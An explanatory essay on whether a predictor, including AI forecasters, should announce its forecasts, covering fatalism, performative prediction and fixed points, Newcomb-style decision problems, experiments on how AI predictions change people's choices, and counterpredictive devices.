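# Whether an agent that can predict the future should reveal what it foresees

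## What foreknowledge is, and why telling it matters

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is to happen. Many forecasts don't affect what they predict; a weather report doesn't change whether a storm arrives. But an agent that predicts what people will do and tells them may change what they do, so after working out what to believe, it still has to decide what to say. Theologians met this problem in prophecy and sociologists in bank runs, and AI researchers have recently taken it up for systems designed only to predict.

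Suppose an analyst at a road authority calculates on Thursday that the coast road has an 80% chance of jamming on Saturday morning. If she only writes the figure in a notebook, it has no effect on Saturday's traffic. But if she reads it out on the radio, some drivers take the inland road or stay home, and the chance of a jam drops to 50%. Her calculation is equally good in both cases, but broadcasting the figure makes it wrong by the time anyone can use it.

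In this story the analyst is the *predictor*, a word that covers any person, god or machine that forecasts events. The drivers are the *hearers*. What she says on the radio is her *announcement*, and it need not match what she believes. (If she wants the broadcast to be accurate, it had better not.)

### Forecast, foreknowledge, determinism, predestination

People confuse foreknowledge with forecasting, determinism and predestination. A coin that someone will toss at noon shows how the four differ. An ordinary forecast gives a probability of heads, say 50%, based on evidence available beforehand. Determinism is the claim that the state of the world at eleven o'clock, together with the laws of nature, leaves only one way for the coin to land, even if nobody could ever do the calculation. Predestination means that an agent with the power to arrange the result, such as a god or a conjuror with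 a two-headed coin, has settled that the coin will land heads. Foreknowledge means that somebody knows in advance how the coin will land, and it requires neither determinism nor predestination. A time traveller who watched the toss knows the result even if the toss was pure chance and nobody rigged it.

The difference between foreknowledge and predestination matters most for disclosure. When an agent announces events it has decreed, people can ask it to change its plan. If it only foresees them, it has no plan to change, and people can hold it accountable only for what it said and when.

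In ordinary usage, foreknowledge is knowledge of a future event, usually one that somebody's present choices could otherwise have affected. *Decision and Foreknowledge* (Gallow, 2021) uses a stricter definition, in which information about a claim is foreknowledge if and only if the claim is at least partly about the future and the future events it is about *cause* the information. This excludes nearly everything people know about the future. Gallow knows that it will snow in Toronto next winter and that he will make mapo tofu for dinner, but neither counts, because his knowledge comes from past winters and present intentions. But the information need not amount to knowledge, and its source can be a time traveller, a crystal ball or a prophetic dream. The source need not exist, because Gallow is interested in how to choose when one takes seriously the possibility of having such a source.

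The University of Notre Dame lecture slides *Free will vs. fate & foreknowledge* introduce the subject with a device from a Ted Chiang story that fits the definition well. The device has a button and a light, and pressing the button makes the light flash one second before the press. People who try to press the button without having seen a flash find that the light flashes first, and people who wait for a flash, intending not to press the button afterwards, never see one.

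The analyst based her 80% forecast on Thursday's evidence, so it leaves out the effect of her broadcast unless she accounts for it. Under the causal condition, foreknowledge of Saturday's traffic would be caused by that traffic, so it would already reflect the broadcast's effect. Telling people can therefore make a forecast inaccurate in a way that it cannot make accurate foreknowledge in Gallow's sense inaccurate. But a truthful source of foreknowledge may have nothing it could say to a counterpredictive device, the philosophers' term for a hearer that does the opposite of whatever it hears.

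### The fatalist argument

If nobody can avoid what somebody foreknows, a warning is useless, and whether to give one is a much less interesting question. So the argument that foreknown events are unavoidable is worth examining.

The Notre Dame slides separate *fate*, the existence of truths now about everything anyone will do, from *fatalism*, the further view that fate rules out free will. Aristotle supplied a route to fate. Take the claim that you will marry on June 1, 2027, and the claim that you will not. If every proposition is either true or false, then each of these is. They cannot both be true and they cannot both be false, so one of them is true already. None of this yet shows that you have no choice in the matter. The quick argument for that goes as follows:

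1. Necessarily, if someone knows that an event will happen, it will happen.
2. Someone knows that the event will happen.
3. So the event will necessarily happen.

Step 1 is true, because nobody can know a falsehood. But the necessity applies to the whole "if ... then" statement, not to the event. If K stands for "someone knows it will happen", E for "it happens" and □ for "necessarily", then □(K → E) and K together imply only E. Getting □E would require □K as well, meaning that the knowledge itself was necessary. The same mistake is easy to spot in an example about the past. Necessarily, if your neighbour knows that you had toast this morning, you had toast. She does know it, because she watched you through the window. You could still have had porridge, and then she would have known something else.

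The stronger version of the argument tries to supply the missing □K, and it does so from the fixity of the past. Nelson Pike gave the standard modern statement in *Divine Omniscience and Voluntary Action* (1965). Jones mows his lawn on Saturday. Eighty years earlier God, who cannot be mistaken, believed that he would. For Jones to have been able to leave the lawn alone, he would have needed the power to make God's belief false, or to make it the case that God had never held that belief, or to make it the case that whoever held it was not God. None of these looks like a power that anyone has. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards had argued along similar lines, and the slides set out his reasoning in steps, which for Jones come to this:

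- Jones has no choice about past events, and God's knowing that he would mow is a past event.
- Jones has no choice about the fact that if God knows he will mow, he will mow.
- If someone has no choice about p, and no choice about the fact that if p then q, that person has no choice about q.
- So Jones has no choice about mowing.

Most people's immediate reply is that God only *knows* what Jones will do and does not *make* him do it. This is true, but it leaves the argument standing, because no premise mentions making. A reply has to reject something in the list, and philosophers have tried nearly everything:

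- Atheists deny that there was any such knower.
- Open theists believe in God but deny that God knows in advance what free agents will do.
- Boethius held that God knows things from outside time, so that the knowledge is not a past event.
- Followers of William of Ockham answer that a past belief *about Saturday* is not wholly a fact about the past, so its fixity is not guaranteed.
- Some philosophers reject the principle that carries "no choice" over from p to q.
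- Others accept that Jones could not have done otherwise and maintain that he mowed freely all the same.

Denying that God exists is a weaker reply than it seems to the argument that foreknowledge rules out free will. According to the slides, one can replace "God knew that Jones would mow" with "it was true that Jones would mow" and get a parallel argument that doesn't mention God. If that argument succeeds, the truth that Jones would mow on Saturday was enough to leave him unable to do otherwise, and a predictor would not make him any freer by keeping quiet.

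The argument from knowledge also works only if the believer *cannot* be wrong. Pike exempted human predictors for this reason. A friend may correctly expect Jones to mow, but Jones still has the power to do something that would make the friend mistaken. So a fallible predictor's foresight does not by itself take any option away from the hearer.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose the predictor announces probability p for some event, and write f(p) for the probability that the event has once people have heard the announcement. The rule f is the *reaction function*. For the coast road, let it be

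f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p.

If the analyst announces 80%, the chance of a jam is 0.9 − 0.4, or 50%, as in the opening story. If she announces 20%, more drivers go out and the chance is 80%. But if she announces 60%, the chance is 0.9 − 0.3, or 60%, so her figure is still right after everybody has heard it. An announcement p for which f(p) = p is called a *fixed point*. The accurate announcement (60%) differs from her accurate private forecast (80%), so it would not be a candid report of Thursday's calculation. Silence leaves the chance at 80%, whereas announcing 0% raises it to 90%. Machine-learning researchers use the term *performative prediction* for forecasting that affects the outcome being forecast.

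The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from a 1948 paper of that title by the sociologist Robert K. Merton. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank cannot pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw, and the bank fails because it cannot meet all the withdrawals at once, though it could have met any ordinary day's. Merton required the belief to be false at the start and to become true through the behaviour it provokes. Most people now use *self-fulfilling forecast* more broadly, for any forecast that comes true because someone announced it. The opposite is a *self-defeating forecast*, which would have come true but fails because someone announced it. Merton called this the suicidal prophecy and left it aside. A radio announcement that "the coast road will jam", with no probability attached, may well be one.

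Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions both make a predictor's record hard to interpret. Merton noticed that the false prophet can point to the closed bank as proof that he was right. But if the analyst's warning clears the road on Saturday, the empty lanes look like evidence that she was wrong.

### Two theories of choice

The form of f depends on how hearers choose, and philosophers disagree about how a rational person should choose when somebody has already predicted the choice. Under *causal decision theory*, one should pick the act with the best expected effects, while under *evidential decision theory*, one should pick the act whose performance would be the best news. The two theories lead to the same choice in most of life.

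Gallow separates the two with a pair of boxes, Lefty and Righty, in a simple relative of Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle of this type. The chooser may take one box, and both contain the same amount of money. Yesterday a very reliable predictor put $100 in each if it expected her to take Lefty, and $10 in each if it expected her to take Righty. Finding herself with Lefty in her hands would be excellent news, worth about $100, and Righty would be news worth about $10. So the evidential theory requires her to take Lefty. The causal theory looks at what each act would bring about, and the money is already in the boxes. If C(L) and C(R) are her degrees of confidence that she will take Lefty and Righty, the value of either act is

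U(L) = U(R) = 100·C(L) + 10·C(R).

With C(L) at 0.7, that comes to $73 whichever box she considers, so she has no reason to prefer one. Gallow, who sides with the causal theory, thinks the pull towards Lefty is an illusion of control. As she leans towards Lefty, she becomes more confident that there is $100 in front of her, and this feels to her like increasing the amount itself.

If the predictor tells her what is in the boxes, Lefty and Righty are worth the same on both theories, and the evidential theorist loses her reason for taking Lefty. If that reason helped make her predictable, the announcement undermines the prediction.

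### Why the question has become practical

AI systems now forecast well enough for people to act on their predictions. On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest in predicting world events, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). However, the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best, and the forecasts reach only four months ahead. Metaculus, which runs the cup, also runs a harder test against ten professional forecasters. Its team of leading bots trailed them by 20.03 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. By summer the gap was 0.26, which Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals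 still beat every individual bot.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Superforecasters are the people with the best track records. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the human scores date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. The objection is fair, and the Institute acknowledges the age of its baseline. But it does not apply to the Metaculus results, where bots and professionals answered the same questions in the same season. Some customers already use AI forecasts in trading decisions, and the start-up Mantic has worked for the British government, as The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports.

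The evidence is thinnest on whether AI systems can predict the effects of announcing their own forecasts. "What will happen if I announce 60%?" is both a conditional and a causal question. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that when the Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that good tests of causal forecasting are only now being built. A system could therefore be excellent at forecasting what happens when no forecast is announced, yet have very little idea how an announcement would change the outcome.

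The analyst with her 80%, or any predictor in her position, has these questions to answer before she speaks:

1. How will the hearers respond, above all when the forecast is about their own choices?
2. Will any announcement still be true after they have heard it?
3. If several would be, which should she make, given that in picking one she partly picks what happens?
4. What do her own rewards push her to say? A *proper scoring rule* pays a forecaster best for reporting her true belief, but only if the report does not affect the outcome. The same worry applies to an *oracle AI*, a system that answers questions or makes forecasts and does nothing else.
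5. How much should she tell? She could give a *conditional forecast*, of what will happen if people take a given action, or a *counterfactual forecast*, of what would happen if nobody ever read the forecast.
6. When should she say nothing?
7. What changes if the choice she foresees is her own, or belongs to an opponent who knows that she can foresee it?

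## How a hearer should respond to a forecast of their own choice, and how people do

The analyst at the road authority had a formula for how traffic would respond to any figure she broadcast. Real predictors have to estimate the response, which is hardest when the forecast is about the hearer's own choice. A driver who hears that the coast road will jam learns something about other drivers, but if she hears that she herself will take the coast road, it is much less clear what she has learned or what she should do.

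### When the predictor keeps the forecast secret

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in a 1969 paper, *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A chooser faces two boxes and may take both or only Box B. She can see $1,000 in Box A. Box B is closed, and a very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in it if it expected her to take only Box B, or left it empty if it expected her to take both. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, cut the sums to $1 and $3 so that they could run the game with real people and real money. Their payoffs are:

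| | Predictor expected "only Box B" | Predictor expected "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Philosophers call taking only Box B *one-boxing* and taking both *two-boxing*.

The causal argument for two-boxing is that it pays $1 more whichever forecast the predictor made, and nothing the chooser does now can change the forecast. If q is her confidence that Box B is full, one-boxing is worth 3q dollars and two-boxing is worth 1 + 3q dollars. A friend who could see into Box B would want her to take both boxes, whatever he saw there.

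An evidential theorist denies that she should use the same q for both acts. Her choice is evidence of what the predictor expected, so Box B is more likely to be full if she leaves Box A alone. Suppose the predictor is right with probability r whichever way she chooses. Then, in dollars,

value of one-boxing = 3r

value of two-boxing = 1 + 3(1 − r) = 4 − 3r.

One-boxing pays more on average when 3r > 4 − 3r, or r > 2/3. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $2.70 and two-boxers $1.30. At 60% the averages are $1.80 and $2.20, so the evidential theorist takes both boxes, as the causal theorist does.

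If the sure sum is S and the possible sum is L, an evidential theorist has enough reason to leave S behind when the predictor's accuracy exceeds (L + S)/2L. In Nozick's version, where S is $1,000, this threshold is 50.05%, barely better than a coin toss. The threshold is much higher in the small-stakes game.

Using a single r for accuracy can mislead. If 85% of people take both boxes, a predictor that expects everybody to do so will be right 85% of the time, even though nobody's choice is evidence of what it expected. Let r₁ be the predictor's accuracy about one-boxers and r₂ its accuracy about two-boxers. The evidential case for one-boxing then requires r₁ + r₂ > 4/3, but for this predictor r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1, so the sum is only 1. A hearer who knows only a predictor's overall accuracy therefore doesn't know how to respond to it.

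Nozick reported that nearly everyone finds the right choice obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over which choice it is, and many on each side think the others are being silly. Philosophers were still divided half a century later, when 39.0% of those in a 2020 survey favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one. A predictor therefore can't work out what a hearer will do by assuming that she is rational, because philosophers disagree about what rationality requires here.

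The philosopher Simon Burgess argues that the right response also depends on whether the predictor has finished gathering its evidence. Until then, the chooser can still influence the forecast, so even a causal theorist has reason to commit herself to one-boxing. Afterwards, Burgess thinks, she should take both boxes, but by then she can no longer influence the forecast that determines most of her winnings. Merely learning that a forecast is coming can thus give a person reason to change how she is disposed to choose.

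### When the predictor tells her

If Box B is made of glass, seeing what is inside amounts to hearing the forecast, and the two theories no longer disagree. The chooser can have $3 or $4 if she sees $3, and nothing or $1 if she sees nothing. The evidential theorist therefore loses her reason for one-boxing, just as she lost her reason for taking Lefty.

The trouble is that a hearer who sees $3 and takes both boxes has made the forecast false. A predictor that knows this about her, and wants to be right, will leave Box B empty. She takes both boxes and goes home with $1, while someone who would stubbornly leave a visible dollar on the table goes home with $3. There are four ways of responding to what one sees, and they differ in which forecasts survive being seen:

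| If she sees that Box B is full | If she sees that Box B is empty | Forecasts that come true | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both | Takes both | "Both boxes" | $1 |
| Takes only Box B | Takes only Box B | "Only Box B" | $3 |
| Takes only Box B | Takes both | Either | $3 or $1 |
| Takes both | Takes only Box B | Neither | $4 or $0 |

Causal and evidential theorists both belong in the top row. Some decision theorists think both are mistaken and that a rational agent should choose among whole rows, which would mean leaving the dollar. The causal theorist can reply that a habit of leaving dollars is worth having when predictors pay for it, but that leaving this dollar makes no sense once the predictor has paid. That seems right about the act, but the predictor still needs to know which row the hearer is in, because the row determines what it can truthfully tell her.

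In the glass-box game, both theories imply that the hearer should take both boxes whatever she sees. In *Death in Damascus*, a case from Allan Gibbard and William Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), the hearer's response depends on the forecast. A woman must go to Aleppo or Damascus. Death, a very reliable predictor, is waiting in the city he predicted she would choose. He isn't watching her, so her journey won't affect where he waits.

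Suppose first that Death keeps his prediction to himself. Count survival as 1 and death as 0, and write C(A) and C(D) for her confidence that she will go to Aleppo and to Damascus. If Death is never wrong, her confidence that he is in Aleppo must equal C(A). On the causal theory,

value of going to Aleppo = C(D)

value of going to Damascus = C(A).

If she is 70% sure that she will go to Aleppo, then Damascus is worth 0.7 and Aleppo 0.3, so she should go to Damascus. But as she packs for Damascus, she becomes more confident that she will end up there, and Aleppo starts to look better. Under causal decision theory, whichever city she expects to go to is the worse choice. Evidential decision theory doesn't favor either city, because going to either one is evidence that she will die.

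If Death tells her whether he is waiting in Aleppo or Damascus, and she believes him, both theories advise her to go to the other city. To keep his record of correct predictions, he must therefore stay silent or tell only people who can't change their route.

The response reverses if she wants the forecast to be right. In a companion case from Gallow, a fairy godmother has left a cake in whichever city she predicts the traveller will visit. If the traveller hears "Aleppo", he goes to Aleppo and finds the cake, and the same would be true of Damascus. A hearer who wants the forecast to be wrong may reason in exactly the same way, yet she refutes it. To predict the response, a predictor has to know both which theory of choice the hearer follows and what she stands to gain from each choice once she has heard the forecast.

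### Foreknowledge and the causal theory

David Lewis, one of the philosophers who developed causal decision theory, thought that decisions made with foreknowledge were much more troublesome than Newcomb's problem. Others have since amended the theory to deal with such decisions, or denied that the troublesome kinds of foreknowledge are possible. Gallow argues that foreknowledge creates no new problem for the theory. On his account, some of the supposed counterexamples come from mistakes about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, others are versions of old puzzles such as Death in Damascus, and the rest aren't problems.

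In Gallow's simplest case, the hearer can take a guaranteed $1 or a guaranteed $100, and an oracle (his word for any source of foreknowledge) tells her that she will take the $1. He thinks she should take the $100. The prophecy hasn't changed what she wants or what either choice would get her.

She may protest that she *knew* she was going to take the $1. Gallow compares this to lying in bed on the morning of an important meeting, knowing that he will sleep in and so miss it. The tempting conclusion that he has no reason to get up is mistaken, because he knows he'll miss the meeting only by knowing he'll stay in bed, and if he got up he would no longer know that. The woman can likewise begin to deliberate, notice her hand moving towards the $100, and conclude that the oracle was wrong or that she misremembered what it told her.

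This seems right, and it limits what a truthful predictor can say. If a hearer always does the sensible thing, any announcement that she'll do something foolish is false. If a reliable oracle tells someone she will take the $1, she is someone who will choose badly, and the forecast doesn't excuse her choice.

Another case shows how a supposed counterexample can rest on a miscalculation. A ticket costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads. The oracle says that the coin will land tails, so nobody should buy the ticket. But if the causal theorist values the bet using the coin's 50% chance of heads, she calculates an expected gain of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, whatever the oracle says. Gallow argues that using the chance is the mistake. Betting doesn't affect how the coin lands, so she should hold the result fixed when she works out what betting would achieve. Given tails, the bet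 loses $50. People follow the same rule in ordinary conversation. When someone declines a bet on heads and the coin lands heads, they tell him that he would have won, not that he would have had a 50% chance of winning.

Intuition favors Gallow's opponents most strongly in a case about a sticker. Two gifts are under the Christmas tree, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal, and you don't know which is which. You have a decorative sticker to put on one of them. The oracle announces that the gift you will put the sticker on contains the toy. Almost anybody who wants the toy would put the sticker on their own gift. Gallow says it makes no difference where you put it, because the sticker can't change which gift contains the toy.

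The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock has proposed a theory that agrees with intuition here and differs from the causal theory in the order of two steps. Four cases are equally likely at first: the toy is in your gift or hers, and the sticker goes on your gift or hers. Hitchcock first supposes that the sticker goes on your gift, which leaves the toy equally likely to be in either. He then applies the prophecy, which eliminates the case where your gift holds coal, so if the sticker goes on your gift, you are certain to get the toy. The causal theorist applies the prophecy first, which leaves one case with the toy and sticker both on your side and one with both on hers. The theorist then considers moving the sticker and finds that this wouldn't change where the toy is in either case.

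One point in Hitchcock's favour is that the sticker is free, and everyone who hears this prophecy gets the toy if they sticker their own gift and coal if they sticker the other. In reply, Gallow asks you to imagine that your sister is choosing and that you can see inside both gifts. If she pays $90 for the right to put the sticker on her own gift, you can see that she has wasted her money, whether her gift contains the toy or the coal.

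The perfect record of people who sticker their own gifts is a selection effect, which also supports Gallow's side. If Santa gives you the toy in half of all years without regard to stickers, your policy on stickers doesn't change how often you get it. If you are determined to sticker your own gift, the oracle can truthfully make this prophecy to you only in years when you already have the toy.

Even if foreknowledge poses no new problem for causal decision theory, it can reproduce the instability in Death in Damascus, which Gallow himself regards as a fault in the theory. Knowing that the problem is old may not help a hearer who wants advice.

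### What a forecast tells her about the options she rejects

A pauper is going into battle tomorrow. He has a 10% chance of surviving without armour and a 90% chance with it, but armour would cost him his life savings. An oracle tells him that he will survive. If he would survive with or without armour, buying it would be a waste of money. But the forecast may be true only because he is going to buy the armour.

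An infallible oracle is right about what actually happens. Philosophers and others who write about oracles disagree about whether the hearer should also treat it as right in the situations she imagines when weighing options she will reject.

On the narrow reading, she should not. The oracle knew which option she would take, and its forecast need not hold for the others. But while she is still deciding, she doesn't know which option the forecast covers, so it's hard to see how she can use it to compare them. If she finds out, she may be able to pick a different option and make the forecast false. Some people conclude that a forecast of one's own choice is useless as advice, even when it's certain to be correct.

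On the wide reading, she should treat the forecast as correct under every option she considers. Its defenders point out that deliberation already involves something similar. In a deterministic world, only one of her options is compatible with the past and the laws of nature, yet she imagines taking the others with the laws still holding. They think it is no worse to imagine that the oracle is still accurate too. But the wide reading fails when the forecast names the choice itself, because nobody can coherently imagine taking the $100 while "you will take the $1" remains true.

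The philosopher Reuben Stern has proposed a theory that holds foreknowledge fixed in this way. It applies to a medical test case that Stern introduced to illustrate Hitchcock's theory. In this case, smoking causes lung cancer by blackening the lungs. The oracle tells a woman who would enjoy smoking that her lungs will blacken, and Stern thinks that she may as well smoke. Gallow adds the assumption that hardly anything except smoking blackens lungs. He argues that she then doesn't know that her lungs will blacken *no matter what she does*. She knows it only if she is going to smoke, and if she smokes and dies of it, her choice will have caused her death.

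Gallow's approach gives definite numbers for the pauper's case. Let surviving with his savings be worth 11, surviving without them 10, dying with them 1, and dying without them 0. Let c be his confidence that he will buy the armour.

- If he is not going to buy, the forecast assures him that going without is safe, so not buying is worth 11. If he is going to buy, the forecast tells him nothing about going without, so not buying is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. On average, not buying is worth 11 − 9c.
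- Buying is worth 10 if he is going to buy. If he isn't, it is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. On average, buying is worth 9 + c.

Buying is better whenever c exceeds 1/5. So under the causal theory, a pauper who expects to buy the armour should buy it, and one who is nearly sure he won't should save his money. As with the cake in Damascus, the right choice under the theory is whatever he was already likely to do.

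The narrow reading seems right for anything the hearer's choice can affect, and the wide reading is harmless for everything else. "The inland road will be clear at nine" is useful to a driver whichever route she is considering, because one car won't change the traffic. But "you will arrive by ten" may be true only of the route she actually takes. Hearers don't reliably notice the difference. A pauper who takes "you will survive" as a promise won't buy the armour, and nine times out of ten he will die, so an oracle that is never wrong could rarely tell him he will survive.

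### How people respond

To see what people actually do, Naito and Shirado ran four preregistered online studies with 1,305 participants. Three of the studies used the boxes with $1 and $3 and required participants to pass a comprehension test before playing. No participant in any study saw a forecast before making the choice it concerned, so the setting is Newcomb's original one with the closed box.

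In Study 1, 200 people played once. Half read that an AI system had predicted their choice and saw a robot whose eyes followed their cursor. The other half read that a random picker wheel had determined what went into Box B. In the AI group, 41% took only Box B, compared with 26% in the wheel group (p = 0.025).

Study 2 repeated the comparison with 601 people and varied how much contact they had with the device beforehand. Some had eight exchanges with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It asked how they made decisions and was instructed to finish by claiming to know what they would do, without saying what. The conversation did not measurably increase one-boxing, which was 42.0% after the chat and 45.0% when people were only told that an AI had made a prediction. With a random generator it was 15.3%, whether or not people had tried the generator first.

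Pooling the two studies, Naito and Shirado estimate that an AI prediction multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The odds are the number of one-boxers divided by the number of two-boxers. The figures from Study 1 alone give a ratio of about 2, and those from Study 2 give 4 or more. Most of this difference comes from the random conditions, where one-boxing fell from 26% in Study 1 to 15.3% in Study 2, while the AI conditions hardly differed.

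Some participants took only Box B even in the random conditions, where no theory recommends it. If a wheel determined what was in the box, a person's choice is no evidence of the contents, and leaving $1 behind gains nothing. Some of the one-boxing with the AI presumably has the same source, whether a taste for gambling or a misunderstanding. Participants' explanations support this. Several who took only Box B wrote that they expected the AI to predict the safe option, so they did the opposite. But if the AI had predicted that, Box B was empty and they earned nothing.

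The remaining one-boxers might be reasoning evidentially, and data from Study 2 can be used to check this. After choosing, but before seeing the result, participants estimated how often in 100 plays the device would match the choice they had made. They estimated about 50 for the random generator. For the AI, their average estimate was 62.1 without the chat and 62.9 with it, though nobody had told them anything about its accuracy. These estimates are better than chance but below the two-thirds that evidential reasoning requires for one-boxing in this game. At 62%, one-boxing is worth $1.86 on average and two-boxing $2.14, so a person with the average belief should take both boxes on either theory.

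One-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates of the AI's accuracy, with no significant difference in either AI condition (p = 0.080 and p = 0.634), so belief in the predictor's accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Naito and Shirado propose a second factor, which they call internal coherence, the degree to which a person expects to end up doing what she anticipates doing. Someone who believes that the AI has read her intention, but feels free to depart from it at the last moment, can still take both boxes.

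Their statistical model, which mixes causal and evidential reasoning, fits the choices slightly better than a purely evidential model and considerably better than a purely causal one. It scores 712.95 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 716.01 for the evidential model and 729.20 for the causal one. The estimated weight of evidential reasoning is 0.682 with the AI and 0.443 with the random generator, but the probability that the weight is higher with the AI is only 82.6%, which they accept is not decisive. The experiments therefore provide clear evidence that an AI prediction changes what people choose, but much weaker evidence that it does so by making them reason evidentially.

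People with higher AI literacy were more likely to one-box (p = 0.011), as were people more willing to take risks (p = 0.003). Beliefs about free will and determinism made no detectable difference.

Naito and Shirado calculate that one-boxing reduced participants' earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%. Across the AI conditions, 42.9% of people one-boxed, and each gave up $1. That was a quarter of the $4 available if the AI always predicted one-boxing, and all of the $1 available if it always predicted two-boxing. The calculation assumes that the forecast was unrelated to the person's choice, as it was in these studies. Against a predictor that was right 90% of the time, one-boxers would have earned about twice as much as two-boxers.

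The 303 participants in Study 3 considered hypothetical everyday situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a forecast of whether you would interview elsewhere, and now a rival firm invites you to interview. Declining the invitation is equivalent to one-boxing. Across three such stories, people made the one-boxing choice 10.6% of the time when there was no forecast, 26.7% when an AI had made one and 36.6% when a human expert had. The difference between the human expert and the AI was statistically significant but not large (odds ratio 1.67, p = 0.032). It may be weak evidence of which predictor people considered better, since some participants objected to companies using AI for such decisions at all. Participants also had no money at stake, since everyone received the same fee.

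Study 4 comes closest to testing how people respond to hearing a forecast. In it, 201 people played five rounds against an "AI" and learned after each round what it had predicted. It predicted one-boxing every time for about half of them and two-boxing every time for the rest. The predictions never changed, but their accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last (p = 0.002). Naito and Shirado describe this as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy and warn that an onlooker could mistake the rise for an improvement in the AI.

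The whole rise came from the group for whom the AI always predicted two-boxing. Simple learning could explain it, since anyone in that group who took only Box B found it empty and got nothing, which is a good reason to take both boxes next time, whatever one thinks of the AI. In the other group, one-boxing stayed level, so repeated predictions of one-boxing did not draw more people into it. But 30.6% of the group who kept finding Box B empty were still one-boxing in the fifth round, twice the rate with the random generator in Study 2. That comparison is loose, because it compares a fifth attempt with a single one and Study 4 had no random condition, but simple learning doesn't explain why so many persisted.

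No AI made real predictions in any of the studies. In Study 1, for example, the program always "expected" one-boxing. People were responding to the idea of an AI predictor with no track record, and a system with a proven record might well affect them more. The results also concern the effect of knowing that a forecast exists, not of knowing its content. They still matter for a predictor that plans to keep its forecast private, because people who know it has made one may already behave differently.

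In all four studies, participants had to choose before they could see inside Box B. Making the box transparent would help to settle why people one-box. Anyone who leaves the $1 for evidential reasons should take it once she can see what Box B contains, and someone who is gambling on Box B would have nothing left to gamble on. A person who still left the $1 would be choosing by policy or deferring to the forecast itself.

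## Forecasts that become false when they are told

A player of the glass-box game can make either forecast false by taking both boxes when she sees that Box B is full and only Box B when she sees that it is empty. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about what would happen if someone who acts this way learned the forecast of a predictor that could not be wrong.

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every object at one moment. In a deterministic world, he thought, it could calculate everything that would ever happen. Suppose someone builds a box with a red light and a green light, and typing in the name of one light turns on the other. If the intelligence has to type in its prediction of which light will come on, it seems that it must be right, because it knows everything relevant, and also that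 it must be wrong, because of how the box works. This is the *paradox of predictability*, and the box is called a counterpredictive device.

The box can be built even in a deterministic world. The philosopher Jenann Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, points out that a deterministic program could do the same job by outputting 0 when it receives 1, and 1 when it receives 0. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), describe a frequent first response, which is to have the intelligence work out an answer and then reverse it before typing. This fails because the hearer acts against whichever answer comes last.

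### Three assumptions that can't all be true

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell reduces the puzzle to three assumptions:

- **Prediction:** there is a process f that accurately predicts the outcome of every process.
- **Rebellion:** there is a process g that, given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
- **Co-implementation:** somebody successfully runs g on f's prediction of what g will do.

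If all three held, g would both do what f predicted and do something different. Mathematicians call this a *diagonal argument*. One takes any procedure that is supposed to cover every case and uses its own output to construct a case that it gets wrong.

People in different fields don't always resolve this contradiction by giving up the same assumption. In computer science, it appears as the halting problem. Suppose a program H could examine any other program and correctly report whether it would eventually stop or run forever. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, then runs forever if H reports that D will stop, and stops if H reports that D will run forever. Once H exists, writing D takes only a few extra lines, so Rebellion is hard to deny. Computer scientists therefore give up Prediction and conclude that H can't exist.

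In the grandfather paradox, a time traveller sets out to kill his grandfather before his father's conception. His own existence shows that the grandfather survives. Most philosophers give up Rebellion in this case. They accept that he fails however determined he is, because his gun jams, he gets lost, or he slips on a banana peel.

Hardly anyone rejects Co-implementation, because nothing about the machine or the hearer explains why the machine would break down or print nonsense every time researchers tried to show the hearer the forecast. The contradiction would also remain even if nobody ever tried.

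When a forecast is about human behaviour, the assumption to give up seems to depend on where the forecast comes from. A machine that calculates from present evidence is in the same position as program H, so it's natural to conclude that it will get some cases wrong. Someone who sees the future event in a crystal ball is in the time traveller's position, and she will fail to make the forecast false.

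### Bob and the prediction machine

In Askell's own example, a machine predicts what people will do next, and it is 99% accurate about a man called Bob as long as he hasn't seen its prediction. But Bob is a rebel. If he hears that the probability of his doing something is 50% or more, he doesn't do it, and if he hears a lower probability, he does. Researchers ask the machine to predict what Bob will do after he sees its answer.

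Bob's reaction function is

f(p) = 1 if p < 0.5, and f(p) = 0 if p ≥ 0.5.

An accurate announcement would need f(p) = p. Since f(p) is always 0 or 1, the only candidates are 0% and 100%, but Bob acts if he hears 0% and refrains if he hears 100%. No announcement is accurate, and none is even close:

| Announced probability | What Bob does | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Acts | 1.00 |
| 30% | Acts | 0.70 |
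| 49% | Acts | 0.51 |
| 50% | Refrains | 0.50 |
| 80% | Refrains | 0.80 |
| 100% | Refrains | 1.00 |

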